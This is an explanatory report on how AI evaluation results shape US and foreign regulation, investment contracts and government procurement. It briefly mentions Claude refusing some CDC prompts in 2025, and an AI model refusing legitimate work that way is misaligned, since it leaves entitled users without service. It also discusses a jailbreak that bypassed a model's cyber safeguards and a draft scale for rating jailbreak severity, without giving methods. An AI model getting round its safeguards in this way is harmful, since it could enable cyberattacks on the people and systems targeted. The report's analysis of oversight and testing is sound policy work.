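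The government lifted its restrictions in stages. Anthropic worked with it to train a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the less protected model, returned first because the government could control who used it. On 30 June the department ended the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

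Neither side has published a score that Fable 5 had to reach to return. The 99% figure covers a single method, and a different one might still work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for research. Outsiders can't tell how much Lutnick's decision depended on the classifier and how much on these promises.

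The benchmark in the June order measures what a model can do, so it would not have detected the problem. Everyone already agreed that the model behind Fable 5 was very good at hacking. The disagreement was about a safeguard test, which is not part of the order's definition of a covered model.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argues that the dispute went badly because developers and governments have no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. It is drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

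- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks that the same technique makes possible.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that works on the first attempt scores high, and one that needs an expert and many retries scores low.
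- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique. It scores high if the method is already circulating online.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic would start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. The company has published too little for outsiders to score the other two criteria.

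If this scale had existed in June, the government and Anthropic would at least have known which facts to look for. Capability gain is fairly quick to test, because an evaluator can give older models the same task and compare the results. Anthropic did this after the shutdown. With an agreed method, CAISI could have done it before the letter went out, and the two sides could then have argued about the same results.

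The scale might not have changed the decision, though, because the proposal doesn't explain how to combine the scores. One jailbreak might unlock a very dangerous ability but take an expert weeks to use, while another might give modest help with many tasks to anyone who copies a prompt from a website. A bank worried about ordinary criminals would fear the second more, but a government worried about foreign intelligence services would fear the first, because those services have experts and time. Lutnick's letter was about military intelligence users, for whom ease and discoverability matter much less, so he could have accepted every score and still imposed the controls.

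Capability gain also has a moving baseline, so the same jailbreak will score lower as public models improve. Anthropic, by contrast, uses a fixed baseline for novel biological and chemical weapons. A moving baseline is suitable for deciding whether to withdraw one product today, since withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It is less suitable for tracking how much danger has built up across all models.

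The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would rate, and they would benefit from a high bar for government action. The scale would not bind the Commerce Department unless Congress or the department adopted it. An agreed standard would probably have helped most in getting the government's action reversed, because Anthropic could have worked towards a published target and customers could have seen whether it had met it.

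### Voluntary review and calls for compulsion

After June, developers had reason to doubt how voluntary the government's process was. On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, another developer released new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and described the arrangement as short-term. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure.

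Lawyers had already advised clients to take the review seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested considering whether release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) predicted that the framework and benchmark would shape expectations about early access. A developer that follows this advice plans for the review even though no law requires it, and a competitor that skips the review then looks careless. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

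Others want a legal requirement, partly for the same reasons. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which two Republicans introduced on 23 July. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for legislation that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

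CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, citing Politico, that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. The bill would require developers to test their most advanced models and have independent evaluators assess them. The government could stop a release only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend a model.

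Under this bill, Lutnick could not have stopped Fable 5 by letter. He would have had to persuade a judge that the bypass made harm on that scale imminent, and he would probably have failed if Anthropic is right about the weaker models. This requirement protects against arbitrary decisions, and it also suits the company that the June decision hurt. But in an emergency, the model would stay available while the evaluator, the department and the court each took time to act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

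The White House has instead moved towards letting companies police themselves. In September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and as a turn away from the scrutiny that the June order had promised. Democrats won majorities in Congress in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

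### Europe, California, New York and China

Other governments already have binding rules, but few of them make release depend on a particular score.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Whether a test result decides release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | No fixed score, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
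| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test against thresholds set in advance and complete a conformity assessment | Yes, usually at a threshold the provider chooses |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Only if the developer's own framework makes it a condition |
| New York's RAISE Act | File a statement with the state and publish safety documents | Only if the developer's own framework makes it a condition |
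| China's rules for public generative AI services | Complete a security assessment and file with the authorities | Yes, on tests of the content a model produces |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This is a cruder test than the NSA's benchmark, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in ability. But a developer knows before training starts how much computation it plans to use, and can't lower the figure by putting little effort into an evaluation. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets the criterion. It must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and report serious incidents.

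The Act therefore requires notification and testing but sets no pass mark. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model off the market. The Commission could therefore treat a model like Fable 5 roughly as Lutnick did, but under a published law with defined duties.

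High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. The EU requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must test them before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Branford and Kraft identified this as the opening gate. It is weak because "appropriate" depends on the use, so the provider usually picks the threshold. For most of these uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment. The EU has postponed the duties until December 2027 for sensitive uses like these, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

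California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes release conditional on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can still release a model after a worrying result, as long as it reports that result.

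SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes in its framework that it will hold back a model above a certain threshold, California's attorney general can sue it for releasing that model anyway. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Because Anthropic's compliance documents are separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the state can't necessarily enforce a strict promise in the policy.

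New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer's test results could have made a release illegal. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties close to California's. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

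China has the most explicit pass marks. A company that offers a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities, in practice before launch. The standards committee TC260 set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which has since become the basis of a national standard. The company, or an assessor it hires, tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer.

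With 1,000 questions, chance affects the result far less than it did in AISI's ten attempts at The Last Ones. A score of exactly 90% has a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 92%. The limit on unnecessary refusals is also sensible, because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything. But the questions cover topics like political content, discrimination and privacy. A model could pass all of them and still be able to take over a corporate network, which is the ability the June order is meant to measure.

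## How benchmark results and capability milestones affect investment

A developer can raise money without passing a test. Investors set their own conditions, but they must do so without seeing how capable the company's next models will be, which matters most. The developer has unreleased checkpoints, internal results and a record of failed experiments, and it has an obvious reason to describe them favourably.

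Economists use "signal" for something a company does or shows that reveals a quality outsiders can't see. A signal works only if a weak company would find it harder or more expensive to produce than a strong one would. A benchmark score can work this way. It usually appears on the day a model is released, before the model has earned much, and investors can compare it across companies. But if a weak developer can get the same score by training on the test items, investors can no longer use the score to distinguish weak developers from strong ones.

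Revenue is harder to fake than benchmark scores, because customers can stop paying for a model they find useless. It also comes later, and a developer can raise it for a while by selling below cost. Reputation changes even more slowly, so a company with famous researchers and rich backers can survive a disappointing model. Because a good model tends to improve scores, sales and reputation together, outsiders can't easily tell which of them led to an investment.

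Any influence test results have on investment is therefore mostly informal and hard to trace. A few contracts, however, tie money or legal rights to a capability milestone.

### Paying in stages

Investors who are unsure about a company often invest in instalments. In *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) propose a similarly staged way to value companies that adopt or sell AI. They treat each milestone as a point where the company can expand, wait or give up, and have experts estimate the probability of reaching it. A conventional valuation adds up the cash flows in a single forecast, which combines these probabilities into one growth rate. The paper applies the method to one energy-software company, which it describes as a demonstration rather than a validation.

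The quality of the milestone affects an investor's expected return. Suppose a developer needs $50 billion and has a 40% chance of building a model worth $100 billion to the investor. A failed model is worth nothing. An investor who pays everything at once loses $10 billion on average (0.4 × 100 − 50). An investor who pays $15 billion now, and the other $35 billion only if a perfectly reliable milestone shows that the model will succeed, gains $11 billion on average (0.4 × 65 − 15).

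That calculation assumes a perfect test. If half of the models that should fail passed anyway, the investor would waste the $35 billion in 30% of cases. The average loss across all cases would be $10.5 billion, which would erase almost all of the gain. With a few more false passes, the investor would do better not to invest.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause

For years, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording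 from its beginnings to its apparent end.

Under the clause, a sufficiently capable model would end Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from denying it. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter left room for dispute because it doesn't specify which work counts or whether the system has to be cheaper than a person.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a much more concrete definition, from documents OpenAI had given investors. Under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accountants can measure profit, but it's a poor measure of capability. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre model if it had a huge advertising business, or nothing from a brilliant one during a price war. And because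 the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to argue about a forecast. The definition did protect the early investors, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could pay them in full.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, it announced another agreement that replaced the AGI milestone with dates and a cap (OpenAI, 2026).

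| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Cloud access to OpenAI's models for developers | Only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI | On any cloud |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

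A lot of money depended on the panel. The announcements don't give the percentage of revenue that OpenAI pays, but its revenue was about $2 billion a month in March 2026, so each percentage point was worth about $240 million a year. The October announcement didn't specify who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or which tests they would use. The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration.

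In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached still stood. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It describes the revenue share as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", from which Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. That reading is reasonable, but neither company has published the contract. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April revision as at least the third since the start of 2025. The companies repeatedly renegotiated the consequences of reaching AGI, but no panel ever announced a decision on whether it had been reached.

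OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era". Under the October agreement, a formal declaration that it had achieved AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong incentive to contest it. Under the April terms, the claim has no contractual effect.

### Amazon's $35 billion

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. It would pay $15 billion by the end of March and the other $35 billion later. GeekWire worked through the filings and found three ways in which the later payment could come about:

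- Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it wanted.
- OpenAI could file to list its shares on a stock exchange, which would oblige Amazon to buy within weeks.
- A "Mandatory Funding Event" could occur, after which Amazon would have five business days to buy. The public version of the contract blacks out the definition of this event.

Many reports have taken the undisclosed event to be AGI. The idea comes from an article The Information published two days before the deal, while the terms were still being negotiated. The article cited three unnamed people who said the $35 billion "could hinge" on a stock market listing or on AGI. Republic World's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment May Depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify this. Amazon's own summary of the agreement mentions only "certain conditions".

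The rumoured clause would have started a payment when AGI was reached, but that reading is unconfirmed, and the milestone could equally be a revenue target or the completion of some data centres. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to reject the AGI reading when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His remark doesn't quite settle the question, because he was describing deals that stop at AGI, not payments that start then.

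Amazon has since invested the full $50 billion in OpenAI. It disclosed this in its quarterly report of 31 July, according to Sina's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (2026). The commitment would otherwise have run until the end of 2028, and Darth Sahara (2026), in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд*, describes the payment of the last $35 billion as early. The payment alone doesn't show that OpenAI reached any technical milestone, because Amazon was free to buy at any time. It would have had sufficient reason to buy if it thought OpenAI's shares had become worth more than the price it agreed in February.

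This freedom also limits what a capability trigger could have achieved. If OpenAI had plainly built a system as capable as people at most work, Amazon would probably have bought the shares without being obliged to. The trigger would have made a difference only if Amazon didn't want to buy, and one likely reason is that it doubted OpenAI's claim. So the clause would have mattered mainly when the claim was in dispute.

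### Why capability is hard to write into a contract

An investor and a developer could avoid arguing about AGI by writing a benchmark score into the contract instead, but they could still disagree about whether a model had reached it. Suppose the investor had to pay $35 billion once a model could finish AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, at least half the time. If a model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, as Claude Mythos Preview did, the developer would say the condition had been met, and the investor would answer that ten attempts are too few to prove it. The two sides would have to agree in advance on the number of attempts, the checkpoint, the harness, the token budget and who pays for the runs. They would also have to choose a test that will still be a useful measure of capability several years later.

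Someone then has to judge the result. The people who know most about frontier models often work for a developer, used to work for one or own shares in one. An outside panel needs the developer's permission to access an unreleased model. Amazon had five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event, which is very little time for a careful evaluation.

If the parties still disagree, they go to court. The Amazon contract allows either side to seek an order forcing the other to perform, and both gave up the right to a jury. If the condition were a capability milestone, a judge with no background in AI might have to decide whether a model had reached it, and $35 billion would depend on the ruling. Neither side would be a trustworthy source of test results, because the developer would have commercial reasons to claim success and an investor who wanted to keep its money would have equally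 strong reasons to deny it.

Investors can avoid most of these problems by choosing conditions that both sides can easily check. SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to put $30 billion into the same OpenAI funding round, paid in three instalments over the year. Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the price of its stock-market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Even the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a more measurable quantity in one place. It allowed Microsoft to use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself, but limited the computing power that could go into the resulting models.

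The same agreement also lets OpenAI release models with open weights if they "meet requisite capability criteria". The announcement doesn't state the criteria, or even whether they set a minimum or a maximum level of capability.

### Stock prices around model releases

Informal influence on investment isn't written into contracts, so researchers look at market prices. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski studied US shares from March 2024 to March 2026 in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). They measured the growth of AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens. Each week they sorted listed companies into five groups by how closely their share prices had recently moved with that growth.

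The researchers then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From the release day to five trading days later, the most exposed companies gained 1.7 percentage points more. Part of this gap reflects ordinary market patterns, such as the tendency of stocks that have recently risen to keep rising. After they adjusted for these patterns, 0.9 points remained, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.9. Around 36 releases by other developers, the gap was 1.0 points before adjustment and 0.25 after.

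The adjusted result for the leading developers is weak evidence of an effect, since the interval just includes zero. The evidence that they differ from other developers is weaker still. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of releases as independent gives a difference of 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.6. The researchers also found that prices began to move before the releases, which suggests that investors had anticipated some of the news. The most exposed companies earned more even in weeks without a major release, by 0.34 percentage points a week, compared with 0.60 over the whole period.

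The study measures the effect of model releases, not of benchmark scores. Its calendar lists dates and model names, and a release brings new prices, new features and a lot of publicity along with any benchmark results. For example, DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but the calendar puts the US market's reaction on 27 January. The model hadn't changed in that week, so its capability can't explain the delay.

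Most of the companies in the study are not AI developers either. AppLovin, the S&P 500 company with the highest exposure, helps app makers advertise. Higher share prices for such companies may mean investors expect AI to increase the companies' profits, but they don't show that a developer with a better score finds it easier to raise money.

### Leaderboards and revenue

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) comes closest to testing whether benchmark scores affect the bond market. It matched 47 model releases to scores on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers. Long-term US bond yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of a closed model and rose by about as much around an open one. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in these yield changes between high-scoring and low-scoring models, or between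 models near the frontier and those far behind it.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that benchmark scores affect investment. The sample is small, and bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, not about one developer. Björkegren also used the scores as they stood on a single day in August 2025, so the scores for older models weren't the ones investors saw at the time.

No published study appears to show that a higher leaderboard rank brings a developer more venture capital, a higher valuation or more research grants. Experiments with simulated funders can't show how real funders behave. The effect would be difficult to study because there are few frontier developers and they negotiate funding privately, often well before they announce it.

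Revenue is a simpler explanation for the investment. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, tabulates the companies' valuations in recent funding rounds, the sales they reported at the time, and the ratio of the two.

| Funding round | Valuation | Annual sales at the reported pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | More than $5 billion | At most 36.6 |
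| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27.1 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | About $24 billion | 35.5 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | More than $47 billion | At most 20.5 |

Anthropic's sales grew about ninefold between September and May, while its valuation grew about fivefold, so investors were paying less per dollar of sales by May. Revenue growth could therefore account for the whole increase in valuation, though this doesn't prove it was the cause, since Anthropic also released better models in those months. Revenue alone also doesn't explain why investors paid more per dollar of sales for OpenAI in March than for Anthropic in February or May. Part of that difference may be due to accounting, because the two companies may count sales made through cloud providers differently.

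Current revenue is also far too small to justify these prices without high expectations of future growth. Peterson calculates that OpenAI would need annual revenue of about $1.3 trillion in ten years to be worth $852 billion today, if investors want a 15% return and the company eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as cash. With a 10% return and a 40% margin, it would need $347 billion. In the first case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash that OpenAI would earn after the tenth year. Investors can't estimate that from this year's sales alone. They have to judge what future models will be able to do, and benchmark trends are one of the few public sources they have. Peterson notes that in their own accounts, investors emphasise adoption by businesses and the use of AI agents for complex work, but he can't establish what they actually expected.

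Capability also affects revenue. In the last week of OpenRouter's data, in April 2026, closed models handled 52% of the tokens but accounted for 85% of the spending. Closed models tend to be more capable, so customers seem willing to pay extra for ability, and a better model can attract investors through its sales even if they never look at a leaderboard. Developers then spend the money on computing power, which helps raise the next model's scores. There is almost no evidence on whether a score attracts capital beyond what its effect on sales would explain.

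Some of the largest investors have another reason to invest, which is that they sell computing power to the developers they fund. Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. OpenAI expanded its own contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years as part of the February deal. Such an investor can profit from a developer's growth even if the shares do poorly, so its decision to invest is a poor guide to what it thinks of the developer's models.

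Better evidence may come from the stock market. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the combined value of Amazon's and Google's stakes at more than $300 billion. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, but not audited benchmark scores. Researchers can now track how a specialised frontier developer's share price moves when a new score comes out. The most useful cases will be scores published on a different day from the model.

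## How public and corporate buyers use evaluation results

Buyers have an advantage over investors because the product they pay for already exists and they can try it on their own work. They also need to know things that public benchmarks don't measure. A tax office can't learn from a high FrontierMath score whether a model reads its forms correctly or whether the supplier keeps the office's records secure.

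A purchase normally has five stages. The buyer decides which suppliers are eligible, compares their products, tries the most promising ones on its own tasks, agrees a contract, and monitors the system until renewing or ending the contract. US federal agencies follow rules on buying AI from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The two main memos, both signed by OMB director Russell Vought, are *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025). Neither memo applies to purchases for national security systems.

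| Stage | Main federal requirement | How a test result can exclude a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Security authorisation and documents about the model | Through a failed security assessment |
| Comparison | Realistic demonstrations, where practicable | The agency drops a weak product from its shortlist |
| Trial | Tests of the proposed products, as far as practicable | The agency rejects the proposal, with no fixed pass mark |
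| Contract | A right to test the system regularly | The supplier refuses the access that the tests need |
| Monitoring and renewal | Regular evaluation of performance and risk | The agency pauses the system or doesn't renew |

### Documents and certificates

An agency can buy most easily from suppliers that already have a government-wide contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office, lists these suppliers in a catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2025. That month GSA (2025) also announced that each agency could have Claude for up to a year for $1. At that price, an agency would spend far more on staff time for a careful trial than on the product.

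However capable its model is, the supplier also has to satisfy security officials. In M-25-22, Vought requires an agency official to authorise an AI system before the agency deploys it. Agencies can draw on FedRAMP, a federal programme that certifies the security of cloud services. Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This certification covers only the security of the service, so a certified model could still give wrong answers.

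M-26-04 adds a set of documents. It implements a July 2025 order by President Trump that federal agencies should buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask each supplier for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, such as a model card, which often includes benchmark scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report output that breaks the neutrality rules

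An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the results of the supplier's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. It can use any of this material to rank competing offers if it announces this in advance. But Vought doesn't require the agency to run a bias test itself, and sets no minimum score for models.

The documents still have legal force. Agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract of a supplier that refuses to correct a violation. By contrast, M-25-22 tells agencies to test what they buy but leaves them to decide how bad a result must be before they act on it.

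Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for allowing suppliers to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is hard to answer, because a supplier that chooses its own bias tests will probably avoid ones that its model fails. As for existing contracts, agencies have to add the new terms only where practicable, and at the latest before they extend the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

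From December 2027, public buyers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will be able to use the AI Act's conformity assessment as a legal check at the eligibility stage of procurement. They will still need to run their own trials, because the provider usually chooses the threshold a system must meet.

### Trials on the agency's own tasks

Under M-25-22, agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" when they evaluate proposals. A busy agency can still argue that a test wasn't practicable. The memo doesn't specify how many tasks to use or how to treat a borderline score.

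The rules are more exact about testing after the award. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the supplier must provide the necessary access and time. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own test data, which should resemble the data the system will handle and should be inaccessible to the supplier. Keeping the test data private helps prevent contamination, where a model has been trained on the questions used to test it. This is harder when the model runs on the supplier's servers, because the agency has to send the questions there. M-25-22 partly addresses this by requiring contracts to ban suppliers from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. It also suggests that agencies consider building test environments on their own networks.

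Here too, an exception allows an agency to let the supplier run the evaluation, provided that the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, "if practicable".

Small agencies may lack the staff to build their own tests, but they can use USAi, a platform GSA launched in 2025 where agencies can try several models before buying one. FedScoop reported that at launch it offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not xAI's Grok. GSA's chief information officer said at FedScoop's annual conference that the platform compares models head to head and gives agencies scores for the models' effectiveness. Neither OMB memo makes a USAi score a condition of purchase.

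The General Services Administration's (GSA) evaluation scores may become more useful. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed in March 2026 to help GSA measure performance, security and functionality in agencies' actual work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The plans include guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

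A good trial result may no longer hold if the supplier changes the model. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, or that the supplier return to the old version if it doesn't. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as someone's housing, credit or safety. Agencies must pause or stop using such a system if it doesn't meet the minimum requirements, as National Law Review explains. Those requirements include human oversight and remedies for the people affected, so a system can fail to meet them even if its answers are accurate.

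### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Department of War, or Pentagon, excluded Anthropic, a supplier that had passed its checks. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Apart from the argument over usage restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. These facts were undisputed before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

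The dispute was about a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude, which the department asked Anthropic to accept in autumn 2025. Anthropic's usage policy had always prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, partly because it had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model wasn't safe for either use. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the term.

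Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. GSA removed Claude from its catalogue and from USAi the same day, so civilian agencies lost the usual way to buy Claude and USAi's comparison of it with its rivals. GSA restored Claude to both the catalogue and USAi after a court paused Trump's order on 26 March.

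Anthropic challenged the supply chain decisions in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

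In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The court held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

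The ruling lets the Pentagon ban Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it, but doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The model's behaviour came up, though no evaluation score decided any of this. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. In California, the government repeatedly raised this incident. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the appeals court also cited past refusals, even though Anthropic had resolved them.

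A refusal can therefore improve a developer's result in a safeguard test but reduce its chances of a sale. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. This worry is reasonable because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. Strong capability scores wouldn't protect them, just as they didn't protect Anthropic, although the government was still discussing work with the company on its Mythos model in August.

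### A bank compares ten agent platforms

Companies can set their own rules, and few publish how they choose. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how the innovation laboratory of a global bank compared ten platforms for building AI agents. These agents can change records or send payments, so a mistake can do more damage than a bad answer from a chatbot.

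The laboratory first cut a long list of suppliers to ten using criteria such as each company's age, funding and clients, so a supplier could be eliminated before anyone had tested its product. A panel of technologists and business staff then watched demonstrations of three kinds of work: credit risk, searching documents to answer questions, and automating routine processes. The panel rated each platform from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including planning, memory, ease of use and the ability to explain its actions.

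Total scores ranged from 32.0 to 69.2 out of 90. Five platforms scored above 61, and the next best scored 43. The researchers consider the groups robust because giving more weight to governance or to ease of use did not change them.

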